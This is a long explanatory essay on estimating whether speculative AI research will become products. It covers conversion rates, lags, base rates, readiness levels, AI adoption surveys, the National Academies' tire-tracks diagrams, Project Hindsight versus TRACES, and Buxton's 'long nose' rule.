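# How to judge speculative AI research by its record of becoming products

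## Comparing unfinished research with finished products

Early-stage research is work that people hope will have a practical use but that no product depends on yet. Productised technology is a technique that people outside the laboratory pay for or rely on regularly. Anyone who funds, joins or regulates early-stage research has to guess whether it will become a product, and people often guess by looking at what became of similar work in the past. In artificial intelligence (AI), people have argued this way for more than fifty years, usually from a few famous cases. A track record is more careful because it is a dated count of past research that includes the work that came to nothing.

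Sceptics often dismiss a speculative AI programme because it has not led to any products. Defenders reply that neural networks, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, also led to none for decades.

Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory that wants to train AI models with less data and computing power, raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion. It had nothing on sale, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*. Stanciuc counts it among the "neolabs", startups that do research first and build products later. Another is AMI Labs, neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun's company, which raised about $1 billion in March.

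This argument dates back to at least 1973, when the Science Research Council, then the main funder of British university science, published a harsh survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. Lighthill (1973), in *Artificial Intelligence*, presented it as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, argues that it reflected Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Many people have since blamed the survey for an "AI winter", a long slump in research. The American computer scientist John McCarthy (1974), in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, objected that the survey did not allow for AI's own scientific aim, the study of problem solving apart from any application. Someone who accepts that aim will not count a missing product as a failure.

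The debate later turned to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned that investors might abandon AI if such large investments did not start to pay off. *DeepMind Results Raise Questions*, a commentary from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, replied that reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward, was too new for its slow progress to count against every other approach. Some of Marcus's critics also disputed his premise, pointing to uses DeepMind had already found, such as cooling data centres.

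### Why neither remark settles anything

Everyone can see the research that became products, but most of the rest has been forgotten. A programme under way today could end up in either group.

Suppose researchers start 100 lines of work. Ten eventually become products, but only two of them do so within ten years. At the ten-year mark, 98 lines have no product, and eight of those, or about 8%, will later become products.

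The defender is right that 80% of successful programmes had no product after ten years. But a funder needs to know how many programmes with no product after ten years eventually succeed, and only 8% do. That figure gives the sceptic little reason to dismiss them, because each programme's chance of success was only 10% at the start.

If successes instead come quickly, so that only one of the ten still lacks a product after ten years, the observer sees 91 lines without a product, one of which will succeed. Ten years without a product have then cut the chance of success from 10% to about 1%, and the sceptic has a real point. So the weight of "it has shipped nothing" depends on how long successes usually take, while the reply "neither had neural networks" should be judged by how many other programmes looked the same and then failed. Most versions of the argument include neither number.

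The dead programmes are hard to call to mind, which is part of why the defender's reply sounds so strong. McCarthy's review has a short list of approaches that AI researchers had by 1974 explored and tentatively rejected: automaton models, random search, sequence extrapolation. Hardly anyone brings these up in an argument about neural networks. (The word "tentatively" was wise. Sequence extrapolation bears at least a family resemblance to the next-word prediction on which developers now train language models.)

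### Conversion, lag and credit

A track record mixes three quantities, and much of the confusion comes from sliding between them.

The conversion rate is the share of research lines that reach a stated end point by a stated date. In the invented example, it is 2% by year ten and 10% with no time limit.

The lag is the time between a stated starting event in research and a stated end point, such as first sale. Only work that reaches the end point has a completed lag. A field can therefore have short or long lags whatever its conversion rate, and an average lag of twenty years doesn't show how many lines of research never reached the end point. Some studies of medicine keep the two questions separate. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* follows chains of citations from laboratory papers towards papers on human health. It defines one measure for the fraction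 of papers whose chain ever reaches human health papers and another for the number of steps the chain takes.

Assigning credit means deciding which research caused a product, and how much of it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy raises this question in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*. Computer vision improved sharply in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images, yet Yann LeCun would have found its design and training method very familiar in 1989. Karpathy thinks the field had lacked the computing hardware and software tools it needed to progress, and he is inclined to credit the thousands of engineers who built them. If he is right, AlexNet's success is a weaker argument for funding speculative ideas.

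The conversion rate also depends on which products are credited to AI research. McCarthy granted that AI's practical contributions up to 1974 had been significant but "mostly peripheral" to its central ideas. His examples were LISP, a programming language developed for AI that physicists then used for symbolic calculation, and time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once and was first proposed partly with AI in mind. The field of the 1960s had a respectable record if these count as AI research that became useful technology, but Lighthill's disappointment looks much more reasonable if they are excluded because someone could have invented them without thinking about AI.

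### The vocabulary of a track record

A research line is a series of works that pursue one technical idea, counted as one case. Virtual machines, programs that make one computer behave like several, are hard to count this way. *Information Technology Innovation* (2020), a report by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describes how IBM began the work in the 1960s and sold systems based on it for decades, while research on the idea had nearly stopped by the 1980s. In 1997 a Stanford group revived it for a different purpose, and cloud computing now depends on it. This history could count as one line with a long gap in the middle or as two lines with a short lag each. Whoever compiles the record has to choose between these counts, which produce different averages.

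A product's lineage is the chain of earlier research behind it. The lineage of the mouse that came with Apple's Macintosh in 1984 runs back through a Xerox research computer of about 1973 to a device that William English and Doug Engelbart built around 1965.

A reference class is the group of past cases a forecaster chooses to compare with the present one. For Flapping Airplanes, it might be earlier attempts to train AI on less data, well-funded startups with no product, or all university research on neural networks. A forecaster will reach a different estimate from each group, and can't tell from the laboratory's own work which is right.

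A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in a group of comparable cases. If 12 of 60 comparable laboratories had a paying customer within five years, the base rate for that outcome is 20%.

Backward tracing starts from successful products and looks for the research behind them. The best-known example in computing is a diagram that the National Academies first published in 1995 and have redrawn several times since. People call it the "tire tracks" diagram because of the parallel bands that run from university and industrial research towards billion-dollar industries. The National Academies say it was used in presentations to Congress to counter the belief that the computer industry had got rich without publicly funded research. It serves that purpose well, but it cannot yield a conversion rate, because it leaves out research that led to no industry and the National Academies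 describe the current version as incomplete and its examples as a selection.

A forward cohort is a set of research works chosen in advance and then followed to see what became of them, so the count includes the failures. One group of medical researchers took 101 laboratory papers from 1979 to 1983 that promised a major treatment or preventive measure, and found five of the promised technologies in licensed use about two decades later.

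### Three positions

Some people think old research is the best guide to coming industries. *The Long Nose of Innovation* (Buxton, 2008) argues that any technology that will matter greatly in the next ten years is already at least ten years old. The mouse took about thirty years to go from first demonstration to everyday use, which Buxton, then at Microsoft, considered typical. The National Academies describe a related pattern, which they call resurgence, in which research stalls and loses money and people, then revives a decade or more later because of a new idea, cheaper computing or new data. Their examples include neural networks and virtual reality. The resulting advice is to keep funding research through the bad years, so that someone is still working on it when conditions improve. AAU, an association of American research universities, uses the history of neural networks to make the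 same case for curiosity-driven work. Its members would receive much of the money, which is a reason to check the argument but hardly a reason to reject it.

Even if Buxton is right that the important technologies of the next decade already exist as ideas, the claim may be of little use to a forecaster, because a very large number of other ideas are the same age and Buxton does not count them. The National Academies are more cautious here than many who cite them. They concede in their summary that it is difficult to know in advance which research will produce results quickly and which will take time.

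The opposing view is that most research promises fail, and the best evidence for it comes from medicine. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, which draws on the count of 101 papers, concludes that "successful translation of research promises is uncommon". *The Translational Value of Preclinical Research*, which reviews forty years of work on the retina, finds that progress towards treatments is still slow, "with substantial attrition", despite heavy investment. This view is strong because its holders have counted failures, but it is a weaker guide to AI because a new drug must pass human trials and then be licensed, while most software needs neither. The medical percentages may not apply to AI even if the method does. Some promises made for AI have also failed. McCarthy, who was sympathetic to the field, complained that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published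 predictions of what computers would achieve by certain dates, and had been wrong about their schemes.

Others think both camps are out of date because AI now moves too fast for older records to apply. Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm with an obvious interest in this view, defends it in a report that 新浪科技 republished in Chinese as *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). The firm argues that a laboratory building foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots, can go from a research breakthrough to paying customers in months, while older kinds of deep technology needed a decade or more. Its evidence is OpenAI and Anthropic, two research organisations that became very large businesses. By its count, investors have put $94.3 billion into 119 neolabs since 2024.

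The growth of those two companies is hard to reconcile with a thirty-year rule. But the claim counts time only from the breakthrough, which may come after years of work and which many laboratories may never reach. OpenAI and Anthropic were also picked because they succeeded. Leonis says that most of the 119 have yet to reach the commercial stage, so it is still unknown how common the quick route is among them.

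The three positions conflict less than their holders think. Most products could come from old research even if most research fails, and the time from working model to paying customer could still have shrunk to months. The mistake is to use evidence about one quantity to draw a conclusion about another, such as treating long delays in the past as a reason to expect eventual success.

### The programme and the forecaster

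The record of a research programme is distinct from the record of the people who predict its success, though the two are easily confused. McCarthy separated them when he answered Lighthill's complaint that chess programs played only at the level of an experienced amateur. He said he had bet £250 that they would do better by 1978, and that he would be disappointed to lose, though "not extremely surprised". He also said he could see no way to set a date after which a failure to master chess would make AI as a whole a disappointment.

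The bet had a date and a stake, so it tested McCarthy's judgement of how fast chess programs would improve. A loss would have counted against that judgement, but it would have been poor evidence against computer chess, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. His refusal to set a date for the field is harder to assess. He was honest about how little anyone knew, but without a deadline nobody can show that a research programme is late, and an outsider deciding about funding needs some point at which to stop waiting.

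People can also confuse a researcher's record with that of the research programme. Leonis found that pricing a neolab often resembles an auction for researchers who are leaving large companies, with investors looking at who is in charge, who is willing to join and who will vouch for them. This is understandable when there is no product or revenue to examine, and a strong researcher may well improve a project's chances. But a founder's earlier success is a single case, selected because it succeeded. It may have come from a different idea under different conditions, and it doesn't show how often the new kind of work has reached a customer.

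## When the clock starts and when it stops

William English and Doug Engelbart built a mouse around 1965. If Buxton is right, the mouse first went on sale in 1980, with the PERQ-1 workstation from 3 Rivers Systems. The general public learned of it from Apple's Macintosh in January 1984, and Buxton counts it as ubiquitous only from 1995, when Microsoft released Windows 95.

It took 15 years before anyone could buy a mouse, with the PERQ, 19 before most people had heard of it, and 30 before it was on ordinary desks everywhere. The 30-year figure suits an argument about everyday use. It doesn't show that research needs three decades of patient funding, because companies were already selling the mouse for the last 15 of those years.

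The measured lag also depends on the starting date. In 1968 the National Research Council of Canada copied the mouse, with its inventors' cooperation, for a music and animation system. People outside the original laboratory therefore had one within about three years. A historian who starts from the Xerox computer of about 1973 gets a lag of only seven years to first sale.

### Choosing the two ends

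The clock can start as early as the first idea, but that is the hardest start to date because someone can nearly always find an earlier idea. A first working demonstration is easier to date, since it usually leaves behind a machine or a written account. The first paper on the exact method has a date printed on it, but researchers may already have spent years on versions that failed, and a lag measured from that paper leaves those years out.

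The possible end points also have problems. A first sale may show demand from only one customer. Lasting profit is better evidence that a technology is commercially viable, but companies seldom publish profits for one technique. A useful technology with a small market never reaches a billion dollars in sales, however quickly it is adopted. Majority use has to be defined for a stated population, such as all adults or all firms.

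Three starts and four ends make twelve possible lags for every technology. These six answer questions that people commonly ask:

| Start | End | Question the lag answers |
|---|---|---|
| First idea | Billion-dollar market | How long might a government have to support a field before a large industry grows from it? |
| First idea | Majority use | How old are the ideas behind the technology that most people use? |
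| First working demonstration | First sale | How long might a laboratory with a prototype wait for a customer? |
| First working demonstration | Lasting profit | How long might investors have to keep paying? |
| First paper on the exact method | First sale | How quickly do companies take up a published technique? |
| First paper on the exact method | Majority use | How long do employers and regulators have to prepare once a method is public? |

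People swap one pair of start and end points for another without noticing. Buxton calls the mouse's thirty years to everyday use typical, but he bases this on a report that followed other technologies only until each became a billion-dollar industry.

Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999) were more careful in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*. They measured the wait between a finished invention and noticeable sales for 32 household products that had succeeded in the United States, from refrigerators to video games. They started from the last patent before launch, because an earlier patent would have made the wait look longer. They stopped at the first year of substantial sales, partly because hardly anyone keeps records of very small sales. Their example of the zipper shows how much the starting patent matters. Its first patent dates from 1893 and the modern version's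 from 1913, but sales took off only in the 1930s.

The wait was 8.3 years on average, with none for the electric knife and 23 years for the dishwasher. Among the 28 products whose sales had already peaked, the peak came an average of 19.6 years after launch. A manufacturer deciding when to build a factory and a historian studying when Americans took up the dishwasher would therefore use very different numbers for the same machine. Products that were slower to find their first buyers were usually slower to reach their peak as well (the correlation between the two waits is 0.68).

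### What readiness levels leave out

Engineers have a standard scale for how far a technology has developed. NASA created technology readiness levels in 1974 so that it could buy technologies at different stages of development for large space missions, according to KTN's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)*. The scale runs from 1 to 9. The National Academies' *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* puts a technology at level 1 when someone has observed and reported the basic principles, and at level 3 when there is a proof of concept. At level 4, a component works in the laboratory. A prototype works in a relevant environment at level 6 and in space at level 7. At level 8, a finished system has qualified for flight, and at level 9 it has flown a successful mission.

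Many other organisations have borrowed the scale. For them, level 9 means that the technology is part of a product and has worked in its intended environment, according to *Appendix VIII* from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

Readiness levels can make the start or end point more precise. "First working demonstration" could mean level 4 or level 7, which may be years apart. But a level has no date attached. KTN calls it a "snapshot", and it doesn't show how long the next step will take or how many technologies never complete it.

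The scale also doesn't require customers. The formal definition of level 9 requires only a successful mission, although NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* describes the top of the scale as "the full deployment of a product in the marketplace". An instrument built for one spacecraft can reach level 9 without anyone ordering a second. The mouse in the Canadian animation system had arguably reached level 9 by 1968, 12 years before the PERQ, because it was part of a working system doing its intended job. Anyone who treats level 9 as the moment a technology becomes a product will underestimate many lags.

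### Methods, applications and adoption

For AI, the most useful division comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They use "invention" for developing new AI methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" for building products and applications with those methods. "Adoption" is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and "diffusion" is the wider social process through which adoption grows. In Narayanan's slides of the same title, a language model is an example of a method, an AI code editor built on it is an application, and individuals' use of the editor to make simple apps is early adoption.

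Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these stages run at different speeds. Methods can improve suddenly, but firms don't gain much from them until they change how they work, which takes decades. Their main historical example is electricity. The gains from electric dynamos didn't appear in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

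Some of their evidence from AI is about decisions with serious consequences. They list about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most of these still rely on simple, decades-old statistical techniques.

One of their examples also shows that stopping the clock at a first sale can record a bad product as a success. The medical-records company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed very accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis.

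This division makes an earlier disagreement look smaller. Leonis Capital claims that AI laboratories now go from breakthrough to paying customers in months, which is about the step from method to application. When Narayanan and Kapoor write of decades, they mean diffusion through a whole economy. Both could be right, and a fund that needs revenue within ten years should care much more about the first claim than a labour ministry would.

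It is less clear that their estimate of decades applies to AI as a whole. Caution and regulation slow adoption most in high-stakes decisions, so the 50 applications are a poor guide to office software. For more ordinary uses, they cite how few working hours involved generative AI in August 2024, but that was within two years of its first mass-market release, too early to show how long the rest of its spread will take. Productivity gains are also an unusually late end point. Electricity took 40 years by that measure, but many factories and homes were using it long before then.

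### Is AI adoption 88% or 25%?

Measuring how long AI took to spread through business requires deciding when it has spread, and current adoption figures differ widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts organisational adoption at 88% in 2025. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures, obtained from Goldman Sachs, that put AI use at about a quarter of American businesses in December 2026.

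The 88% comes from an annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. It is the share of respondents who say that their organisation uses AI in at least one business function, so a multinational counts as using AI even if only its marketing department regularly uses a chatbot. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports 89% in the latest round, which surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries. Of these, 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

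The Census Bureau surveys American businesses of every size and counts each one equally, so a two-person plumbing firm has the same weight as a national bank. About 57% of firms have fewer than five employees. The bureau asks whether the business used AI in the past two weeks. Larger firms use AI more. In the spring of 2026, the rate was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, compared with just under 20% overall, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

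Other surveys fall in between. The Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three from late 2025. The working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) counts the same Census survey answers both by firm and by the number of people each firm employs.

| Share | What it counts | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | Survey respondents, worldwide, whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | May–June 2026 | Tinkoff and colleagues |
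| 78% | US workers whose employer uses AI, estimated from a survey of executives | November 2025 | Allen |
| 41% | US workers who say they use generative AI at work | November 2025 | Allen |
| 32% | US firms that use AI, weighted by how many people they employ | November 2025–January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| 25% | US businesses that use AI, each counted once | December 2026 | Lichtenberg |
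| 18% | US firms that use AI, each counted once | November 2025–January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| 12% | US workers who used generative AI at work every day in the previous week | November 2025 | Allen |

Allen thinks most of the spread comes from whom each survey samples and what it counts. That surely explains part of it, but in the working paper, weighting the Census answers by employment only raises the figure from 18% to 32%, still far below the executives' 78% for roughly the same months. The rest of the gap probably has more to do with how the surveys word their questions and who answers them. Allen mentions that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report that they use AI.

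A survey's wording alone can greatly affect its results. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about use in any business function. Reported use in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points between the old series and the new one, to more than two and a half times its earlier level. Actual use is unlikely to have grown that much in between. McKinsey has also changed its definition of AI use several times. In 2017 an organisation counted only if it used AI in a core part of its business or at scale, and now regular use in one function is enough. Anyone measuring a lag from either series should first check that the question stayed the same.

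If the end point is "half of businesses use AI", AI reached it years ago by McKinsey's count. By the Census Bureau's count, AI is only halfway there, so the full lag can't yet be measured. AI also falls short of half on stricter measures in McKinsey's data. Among organisations that use AI, 44% have begun to scale it across the enterprise, and only 37% of respondents credit it with any contribution to operating profit.

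### Starting dates for generative AI

Stanford HAI also reports that generative AI reached 53% of people within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. That figure comes from a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Elsewhere, the same publication cites Microsoft's estimates for the second half of 2025, which put AI use in the United States at 28.3%.

The comparison with older technologies depends on the starting year chosen for each. Stanford HAI uses 1981 for computers, when IBM released its PC; 1995 for the internet, when it opened to commercial traffic; and 2022 for generative AI, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Other years are also defensible. Kohli and colleagues date the launch of the personal computer to 1975, which would make its spread look even slower. But counting generative AI from 2020, when developers could already pay to use OpenAI's language models, would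 turn its three years into five. Generative AI would probably still have spread faster than computers, because computer use had reached only 69% about two decades after the IBM PC.

Narayanan and Kapoor object, more convincingly, that the comparison ignores how much people use the technology. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. A personal computer was also expensive, so buying one was a bigger commitment than opening a free website. They suggest that generative AI might well have spread more slowly than the PC if adoption were measured in hours of use.

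### Deployment delays in coding and healthcare

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release, and medical AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years before they are widely deployed. During that time, regulators approve them, hospitals fit them into clinical work and doctors learn to use them.

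The healthcare figure is a year or two longer than the coding figure, but the two start at different points. The coding figure starts when a company releases a finished product, and the healthcare figure starts at a research result, before any hospital can use the system. A fair comparison would add the time between the first good research results for coding assistants and their release, or start the healthcare figure at regulatory approval. Healthcare may well be slower on any definition, since a programmer can install a coding assistant without waiting for a regulator, but these ranges can't show by how much. "Widespread" is also vague enough that either figure could change by a few years depending on how the word is defined.

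### Fixing the dates in advance

Someone who picks the start and end dates after seeing the history can get almost any lag. The lag for the mouse is four years if counted from the PERQ to the Macintosh, and thirty if counted from Engelbart's laboratory to Windows 95. Even without being dishonest, an advocate of patience will find the longer count more natural, and an impatient investor the shorter one.

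The remedy is to define the start, the end and the unit in writing before looking at any cases, in enough detail that two people working separately would choose the same dates. For research on training AI with less data, the clock might start at the first public demonstration that a model trained by a given method matches a standard model on a named test. It might stop in the first year that at least ten outside organisations pay for a product that depends on the method. The unit would be one research line. The number ten is arbitrary, but that does little harm if it is the same for every case.

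If the clock stops when adoption reaches half, the compiler should specify whether that means half of firms, workers or working hours. The compiler should also publish every date collected, including those the chosen definition doesn't use, so that a reader who cares about profit rather than first sale can work out a different lag from the same cases.

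## Tracing successful products back to their research

Many of the best-known estimates of the lag between computing research and products come from backward tracing. A historian picks a product or industry that has already succeeded, lists the technical ideas it needed, dates each one and links earlier work to later work.

Secure web connections, for example, let people send private information to a website, and Netscape's software offered them from 1995. The appendix to the National Academies' 2020 report gives dates for the main ideas behind them. RAND researchers worked on packet switching, which cuts messages into pieces and routes them separately, in 1961. TCP, the protocol that makes delivery reliable, dates from the 1970s. Researchers at Stanford and MIT developed public-key cryptography, which lets two computers communicate privately without first sharing a secret, in 1976 and 1977.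 Tim Berners-Lee built the World Wide Web at the physics laboratory CERN in 1990.

The lag is 34 years measured from packet switching and five from the Web. Both figures are correct. A diagram can show all four ideas, but anyone who wants a single number has to choose which idea to measure from.

The links between research and a product are harder to establish than the dates. The National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) warns that tracing products back to research has "rarely if ever" revealed a direct path from research funding to value. Historians more often find a tangle of small contributions and chance conversations, and they have to leave most of it out to produce a readable account of a product's origins.

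### How the tire tracks diagrams choose their industries

The Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, part of the National Academies, produces the tire tracks diagrams and chose the industries in them by revenue. The Computing Research Association says in a post about Buxton's article that the 1995 version covered nine billion-dollar sectors that "bore the stamp of federally-supported research", and that the board found ten more in 2003. The original nine were timesharing, graphics, networking, workstations, windows, RISC processors, chip design, disk arrays and parallel computing.

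So the industries had to be large and have federal research behind them. If the board looked only for such industries, the diagram can't show how many others reached a billion dollars without federal help. A billion dollars also buys less each year, so unless the board raises the threshold with prices, a recent industry will cross it sooner than an equally large one did in 1985.

Later versions added a second threshold at $10 billion. Mark Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, described the 2016 update, the sixth version of the diagram. It showed that personal computers had passed $1 billion in annual revenue in the mid-1980s and $10 billion in the early 2000s, while robotics had passed only $1 billion. The update also moved the start of microprocessor research back to 1965, because important work on computer design came before the microprocessor was invented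 in 1971. The correction sounds reasonable, but it lengthened the measured lag without any change in the industry.

People have mostly used the diagrams to defend research budgets. The computer scientist Ed Lazowska discussed one at length in testimony to a House committee in 2004, and the Computing Research Association's post follows the diagram with a complaint about that year's cuts. Hill thinks the diagram should prompt readers to ask whether America would have led these industries without the funded research, and whether it should fund more now. These are good questions, but the diagram can't answer them because it leaves out industries that lacked such research, as well as research that never led to an industry.

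### First products came much sooner than large markets

Buxton took his figures from a 2003 presentation to the board by Butler Lampson, then a colleague at Microsoft, who measured the time until a technology became a billion-dollar industry. Buxton took them to mean that twenty years was typical and thirty "not at all unusual". His examples of thirty-year technologies are the mouse and the RISC processor, a chip that gains speed by using a small set of simple instructions.

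The dates in the 2020 appendix give a very different impression of RISC. Stanford researchers began their project in 1981. The project's leaders helped found a company, MIPS, which released its first processor four years later, in 1985. Even counting from 1975, when IBM began the research processor that inspired the Stanford work, the lag is ten years.

Other technologies in the appendix also reached customers fairly quickly. They include Ethernet, which connects computers within a building, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person.

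| Technology | Research on the method itself | First product or company | Lag | Earlier work in the same entry | Lag from earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet | 1974, Xerox PARC | 1981, 3Com's first product | 7 years | 1971, University of Hawaii wireless network | 10 years |
| Public-key cryptography | 1976, Stanford and MIT | 1982, RSA Security | 6 years | None listed | – |
| RISC processors | 1981, Stanford | 1985, MIPS R2000 | 4 years | 1975, IBM 801 | 10 years |
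| Differential privacy | 2006, Microsoft Research | 2016, Apple's iOS 10 | 10 years | 1980, Purdue University | 36 years |

The date for public-key cryptography is the year a company began to commercialise it. Using the first product named in the appendix, Lotus Notes in 1986, would make the lag ten years.

These lags run from four to ten years, well below Buxton's twenty, mostly because they are measured to an earlier end point. Public-key cryptography had a company behind it within six years, but it took 19 to reach the general public through Netscape's browser. Kerberos, MIT's 1988 protocol for proving a user's identity on a network, was used in a shared file system in 1989, but Microsoft didn't make it the default in Windows until 2000. Apple and the US census both use differential privacy, but it may never reach Lampson's end point, a billion-dollar market of its own.

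Some technologies were slow by any measure. Harvard researchers had a working head-mounted display in 1968, but the appendix dates rapid industrial innovation in such displays only from about 2015. These four rows are among the easiest to date. Many others give only "the late 1980s" or "academic research in the 1970s", and an occasional date is wrong. For example, the appendix puts Hashcash, a forerunner of Bitcoin's method, in 1977, twenty years too early. Anyone computing lags from this list should check the dates first, and even then an average won't be reliable to the nearest year.

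Still, the difference is large enough to matter. The four-to-ten-year lags are more relevant to a laboratory that already has a working method, while the twenty-to-thirty-year lags are more relevant to a government hoping for a new industry. Both ranges apply only if the research succeeds.

### Why Project Hindsight and TRACES disagreed

In the 1960s, two US government agencies used backward tracing to find out how much basic research contributes to useful technology, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

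The Defense Department wanted to know whether its research spending had produced better weapons. For *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), teams of scientists and engineers studied 20 pieces of military equipment, including a howitzer, sea mines, a transport aircraft and the Minuteman missiles. They compared each with an older system that did roughly the same job and looked for science or technology that the older one had not used. They asked the design engineers where each advance had come from, interviewed that source, and repeated the process until they reached whoever had the idea. They worked backwards because researchers often don't know how other people later use their work.

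The teams counted "events", each a new idea together with the early work to test it. They documented 710 events and classified 91% as technology and 9% as science. In 98% of the science events, the scientist had been working with a practical problem in mind. Sherwin and Isenson reported in *Project Hindsight*, an article in *Science*, that only 0.3% of all events came from undirected science, done simply to extend knowledge. They added that only 10% of the innovations existed when the older systems were designed, so most of the improvement came from recent work.

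This was unwelcome news for the National Science Foundation, which pays for a great deal of basic research. It commissioned a study of its own. For the National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), researchers at the IIT Research Institute in Chicago traced five innovations:

- magnetic ferrites, compounds used in early computer memory
- the video tape recorder
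- the contraceptive pill
- the electron microscope
- matrix isolation, which traps molecules in a solidified gas so that chemists can study them

They found that all five originated in "nonmission" research, which is done without a particular application in view. This research made up about 70% of the events they traced.

Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each group looked. The Hindsight teams generally stopped at 1945, although they accepted some science from as early as 1935. The TRACES researchers went back as far as the 1850s. Their history of ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with the first commercial use in the early 1950s. Across their cases, nonmission research peaked twenty to thirty years before the innovation. For a weapon designed in 1960, that peak would fall in the 1930s, which Hindsight mostly left out.

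Suppose a product of 1965 drew on six scientific discoveries from before 1940 and four pieces of engineering from the 1950s. Someone who traces its origins back only to 1945 would find that science contributed nothing, but going back to 1850 would raise science's share to 60%.

The choice of cases widened the difference between the studies' answers. When an engineer compares a new sea mine with an old one, the science they share isn't counted. Both depend on Maxwell's equations, so Maxwell gets no credit for the improvement. The Hindsight teams traced fewer than 16% of their technology events to science done since 1935. The rest came from nineteenth-century theory, trial and error, or inventions that needed no scientific explanation. The TRACES researchers chose mostly new kinds of product, which had no close predecessor for comparison. They also had only five cases, far too few to support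 a general percentage.

Counting events is a crude measure. Hindsight gave the work on the transistor no more weight than an improvement in welding aluminium. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering defended this by pointing out that a transistor would do little for a missile's computer if the other components were bulky and unreliable. That shows the missile needed all of them, but not that they were equally hard to replace.

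Hindsight's low figure for science came from its rules and not, it seems, from carelessness by its teams. Two teams studied the same torpedo separately, and one investigated almost 40% more events than the other. The larger set included about 90% of the smaller one, and the breakdown by funding source, type of organisation and cost was essentially the same. Another group following the same rules would probably have reached a similar result.

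The final report is also more cautious than its reputation. It states that nobody can draw valid conclusions from the project about the long-term value of undirected basic research, because many of the important events happened outside the period it studied. Even so, its director, Colonel Raymond Isenson, suggested that a department interested only in knowledge for weapons might spend about a tenth as much on science as on weapons technology, but he warned against applying the ratio directly to the department's budget. The warning was wise, because someone starting from the TRACES percentage could just as easily argue for spending more on science than on technology.

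Hindsight is the better guide for a manager who wants to improve an existing product within ten or fifteen years. TRACES is more relevant to a funder of speculative research, but it offers less evidence. Both studies reached conclusions that suited the organisations paying for them. Hindsight found that the Defense Department had directly funded 85% of the useful events, and TRACES found that everything began with the kind of research the National Science Foundation supports.

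Researchers have kept using the approach. *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) draws on studies of the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and the Stinger and Javelin missiles, all of which had gone into full-scale production.

### Can Buxton's ten-year rule fail?

Under Buxton's rule, any technology that will have a significant impact in the next ten years is already at least ten years old. For the rule to hold every year, every important technology must take at least twenty years to go from basic concept to impact. For example, if a technology first has a significant impact in 2020, someone applying the rule in 2010 would expect it to have existed by 2000.

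But if twenty years is typical, as Buxton says, a good many technologies presumably take less, and each of them breaks the rule. In 1988, for example, the rule would have implied that everything likely to matter by 1998 had existed since 1978. But Berners-Lee built the Web in 1990, and by 1998 Google's founders were starting a company to search it.

A defender can reply that the Web combined hypertext with computer networks, and that both ideas were decades old. Buxton allows this because he requires only that "the basic concept" be known. But the same argument could explain away any other exception. If Ethernet at Xerox is too recent, the defender can go back to the Hawaiian network, and then to packet switching in 1961. Differential privacy becomes 26 years older if its history begins at Purdue. Almost every invention has some related earlier idea, so a rule that accepts all of them can't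 fail and is of little use to a forecaster.

To test the rule, someone would first have to decide what counts as the same technology, for example a published, working demonstration that performs the same main function. A second person, who doesn't know when the demonstrations were published, could then list technologies that first became important between 2010 and 2020, and the first person could check how many had such a demonstration by 2000. The rule might well hold for most of them but probably not all, so Buxton's "any" would have to become "most".

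The rule is most defensible as advice to search the old literature before trying to invent something. Buxton was writing for companies, which he thought paid too much attention to invention and too little to improving what already existed. He says the old concept is known, "or knowable to those who care to look", and that neglected ideas are waiting for someone to exploit them. He also argues that people who shorten the wait by 10% to 20% (two to four years on a twenty-year lag) contribute at least as much as those who had the original idea.

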